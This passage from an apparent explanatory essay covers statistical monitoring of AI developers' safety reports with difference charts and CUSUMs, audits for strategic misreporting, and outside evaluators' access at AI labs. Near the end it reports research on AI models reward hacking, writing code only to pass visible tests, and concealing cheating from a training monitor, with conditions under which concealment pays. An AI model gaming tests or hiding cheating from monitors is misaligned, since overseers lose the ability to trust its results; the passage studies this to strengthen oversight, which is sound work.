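| 1,000 | 250 | 0.99 | 410 | 140 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 260 | 60 | 15 |
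| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.49 | 200 | 37 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.46 | 170 | 32 | 9 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.16 | 23 | 5 | 2 |

Beyond about 4,000 prompts, the evaluator gains little by testing more, because the developer's sampling error remains. To detect a bias of 0.1 points within two years of monthly reports, both the developer and the evaluator need large samples. Detection delay is measured in comparisons, so checking reports less often makes it longer in months. With 1,000 prompts on each side, detecting a half-point bias takes 15 comparisons, or 45 months for an evaluator who can check only every third monthly report.

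If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model has become worse, she can ignore the developer's figure and chart her own. With 1,000 prompts, her chart detects a rise to 2.5% after about nine reports, compared with 15 for the difference chart, because her chart contains only one sampling error. But she has to estimate the baseline, and she learns nothing about how accurate the developer's reports are.

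A third option is to regrade the developer's stored answers. If the judge changes its verdict on 0.5% of answers between runs, the noise in regrading 1,000 answers is only about 0.2 points, and a half-point discrepancy would show up after about three reports. But regrading can't reveal that the developer chose which of several genuine runs to report, unless the evaluator can also see a log of every run.

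### Audits that judge one report at a time

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated audits of a company that reports a metric twelve times, once every six months. On each audited report, the auditor compares the reported rate *r* with a verified rate and flags the report if the gap exceeds

ε + 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

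where *n* is the sample size behind the report and ε is an optional tolerance, which they set to zero in the main tests.

To see how often the rule flags honest companies, Burnat and Davidson ran 200 simulations in which the only error was sampling noise. The rule flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of audited reports, close to the intended 5%. Over four audits, 16.5% to 19.5% of honest companies received at least one flag. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of audits reduced this to 6.5% or less, but in one set of simulations it delayed the average detection of misreporting from 2.7 to 4.2 rounds.

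Their auditor knows the true rate exactly. A real evaluator has sampling error too, and if her sample is as large as the developer's, this rule would flag about 17% of honest reports. She should instead use the standard error of the difference between her estimate and the developer's.

Burnat and Davidson found that a company that knows how the auditor works can sometimes misreport without being flagged, and that no single safeguard they tried prevents every kind of misreporting. They propose two safeguards:

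- **A minimum sample.** The auditor flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. This also flags honest companies that have few cases to report.
- **Escalation.** After finding a gap of more than four points, the auditor checks every later report. Against a constant five-point misreport, this halved the total misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with an audit every third round. The first detection came later, after four rounds instead of two, because the routine audits were less frequent.

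In a separate test, the simulated company did not know the audit dates. In all 30 runs, the auditor caught both of the simple kinds of misreporting tested, after an average of 1.3 rounds for one and 2.1 for the other.

The simulated metric was usually between 30% and 55%, so these numbers don't apply to a failure rate of 2%. For a report of 2% on 1,000 prompts, the rule allows a gap of 0.87 points, so a developer could understate the rate by half a point in every report and stay within the limit.

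A CUSUM would add up these repeated gaps, but Burnat and Davidson left sequential audit policies for later work. The calculations above suggest the gain could be large. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a rule that tests each difference separately and gives one false alarm in 931 reports would need about 86 reports to detect a half-point bias, whereas the CUSUM would need 15.

Nagaraj (2026) proved in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* that monitoring with finite precision always leaves some changes too small to detect, and this limit applies even to sequential tests. The proof doesn't give how large a change can go undetected.

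### What an alarm establishes

An alarm means the data no longer fit the analyst's assumptions about an unchanged series. The model may have become worse, but the judge may also have become stricter, the noise may be larger than the assumed SE, the estimated baseline may be too low, or the alarm may be due to chance. On a difference chart, an alarm may also mean that the developer and the evaluator tested different versions of the model, or that only one of them left a safety filter on.

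None of these possibilities implies intent. Burnat and Davidson cite an audit of the EU's database of content-moderation decisions, which found inconsistencies in what social media platforms reported but did not identify any strategic intent behind them.

It makes sense to start with the checks that are cheap and need only documents:

1. Recalculate the failure rate from the published counts and look for later corrections.
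2. Find out whether the prompts, judge, settings or model version changed.
3. Redraw the chart with a larger SE and a slightly higher baseline.
4. Run the current test on a stored older model, to see whether the measurement has shifted.
5. Test the current model on fresh prompts.
6. Compare that result with the published one, and ask the developer how many runs and analyses it carried out.

The third check can change the conclusion. In the worked example with twelve reports, *C* reached 5.49 and raised an alarm. If the true noise were 1.3 times the assumed SE, *C* would have reached only 3.3. The analyst would then have reason to keep watching and ask for better noise estimates, but not yet to conclude that the model had become worse.

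### Dating the change

In the worked example, the chart's last zero indicates that the shift began at report 5, so a search for causes would start with whatever the developer changed just before that report.

The estimated start of the rise is uncertain, and the chart's steps can be used to calculate by how much. For a chart with *k* = 0.5, the sum of *z* − *k* from any starting report to the alarm is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under a 1 SE rise beginning there than under no rise. The sum is 5.49 from report 5, 4.99 from report 4 and 4.63 from report 6. A start at report 5 fits the data only 1.6 times (*e*^0.50) as well as a start at report 4, and 2.4 times as well as a start at report 6. Every start from report 3 to report 8 fits at least a seventh as well as the best one. With monthly reports, the analyst should look for causes across about half a year.

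### When to reset the chart

How the analyst adjusts *C* after an alarm depends on the cause. If a published figure was wrong or the test had changed, the analyst corrects the data and recalculates the chart from the affected report onwards. Resetting *C* to zero would discard valid evidence from the other reports.

If a large fresh sample shows that the rate is still at the baseline, she can treat the alarm as false and restart from zero. She can also restart with the original baseline after the developer has repaired a real decline. In that case, a head start of *h*/2 shortens the delay in detecting that the repair didn't work.

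A real decline is harder to handle when the developer decides to accept it, perhaps because users wanted fewer refusals. Setting a new baseline at 2.5% lets the chart detect further changes, but it hides the earlier decline, just as comparing each release only with the previous one does. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original chart and adding a second one for the new level.

The analyst should not reset a chart just because the developer has offered an explanation. She should keep adding new reports to it until someone has tested the explanation. A difference chart should keep its baseline of zero unless the two parties have measured and documented a difference between their set-ups.

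### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

Several of these checks require access that only the developer can grant. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto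 their conclusions.

Redactions can still prevent others from checking an evaluator's work. After METR published a report on how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Readers of a redacted report therefore have to trust the evaluator much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer, although the evaluator has less reason to make the figures look good.

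At OpenAI, access was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's pilot comes closest to a check of published safety metrics. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.
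- OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions.
- Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to that of an employee. The transcripts might allow a recount of past results, but six weeks would give only one or two points for a difference chart. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

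Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right also matters for control charts, because an analyst needs to know whether the evaluator or the developer chose which results to check.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's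 pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access.

Better access to released models would also leave the period before release uncovered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before releasing it. A chart of system-card figures has no data from that period.

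Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power when it has grounds to investigate, but the power doesn't by itself produce the regular measurements that a difference chart needs.

### Penalties and concealment

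If every alarm leads to a penalty, a developer has a reason to avoid alarms by means other than making its models safer. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a similar problem in the training of AI models, where a monitor looks for cheating and the developer withholds the reward whenever it finds some. In Hochberg's mathematical model, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

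*d*(open) − *d*(concealed) > *c*,

where *d* is the chance of detection and *c* is the cost of concealment, measured as a fraction of the reward. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, concealment pays unless it costs more than 70% of the reward.

On tasks that the AI model can't solve honestly, a penalty for cheating stops it only if the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating. If cheating and concealment each reduce the reward by 5%, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. Fewer detections after a penalty can therefore mean either less cheating or better concealment. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one, which is similar to using a difference chart.

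The evidence for this concern is mixed. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of coding models, which varied the penalty applied when a detector found signs of deception. In these runs, stronger penalties were associated with fewer large gaps between a model's results on visible and hidden tests, which suggest that the model wrote code merely to pass the visible ones. Such gaps occurred in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty.

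Concealment is probably much riskier for companies than for models in training, since employees may talk and a false safety report could bring lawsuits. But where publication is voluntary, a company can stop publishing a metric that is getting worse. Hochberg's model doesn't include this option, and a CUSUM chart can't detect a decline in unpublished figures.

These considerations favour penalties for poor reporting rather than for honestly reported bad results. A regulator could penalise missing reports, undisclosed changes to a test, and differences from an independent measurement that the developer can't explain. A truthfully reported decline would instead lead to retesting and repairs. Hochberg similarly proposes that developers report incidents and fixes to an independent body, along with evidence on whether each fix worked.

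An automatic fine for every alarm would also punish developers for the false alarms that any large set of charts produces.
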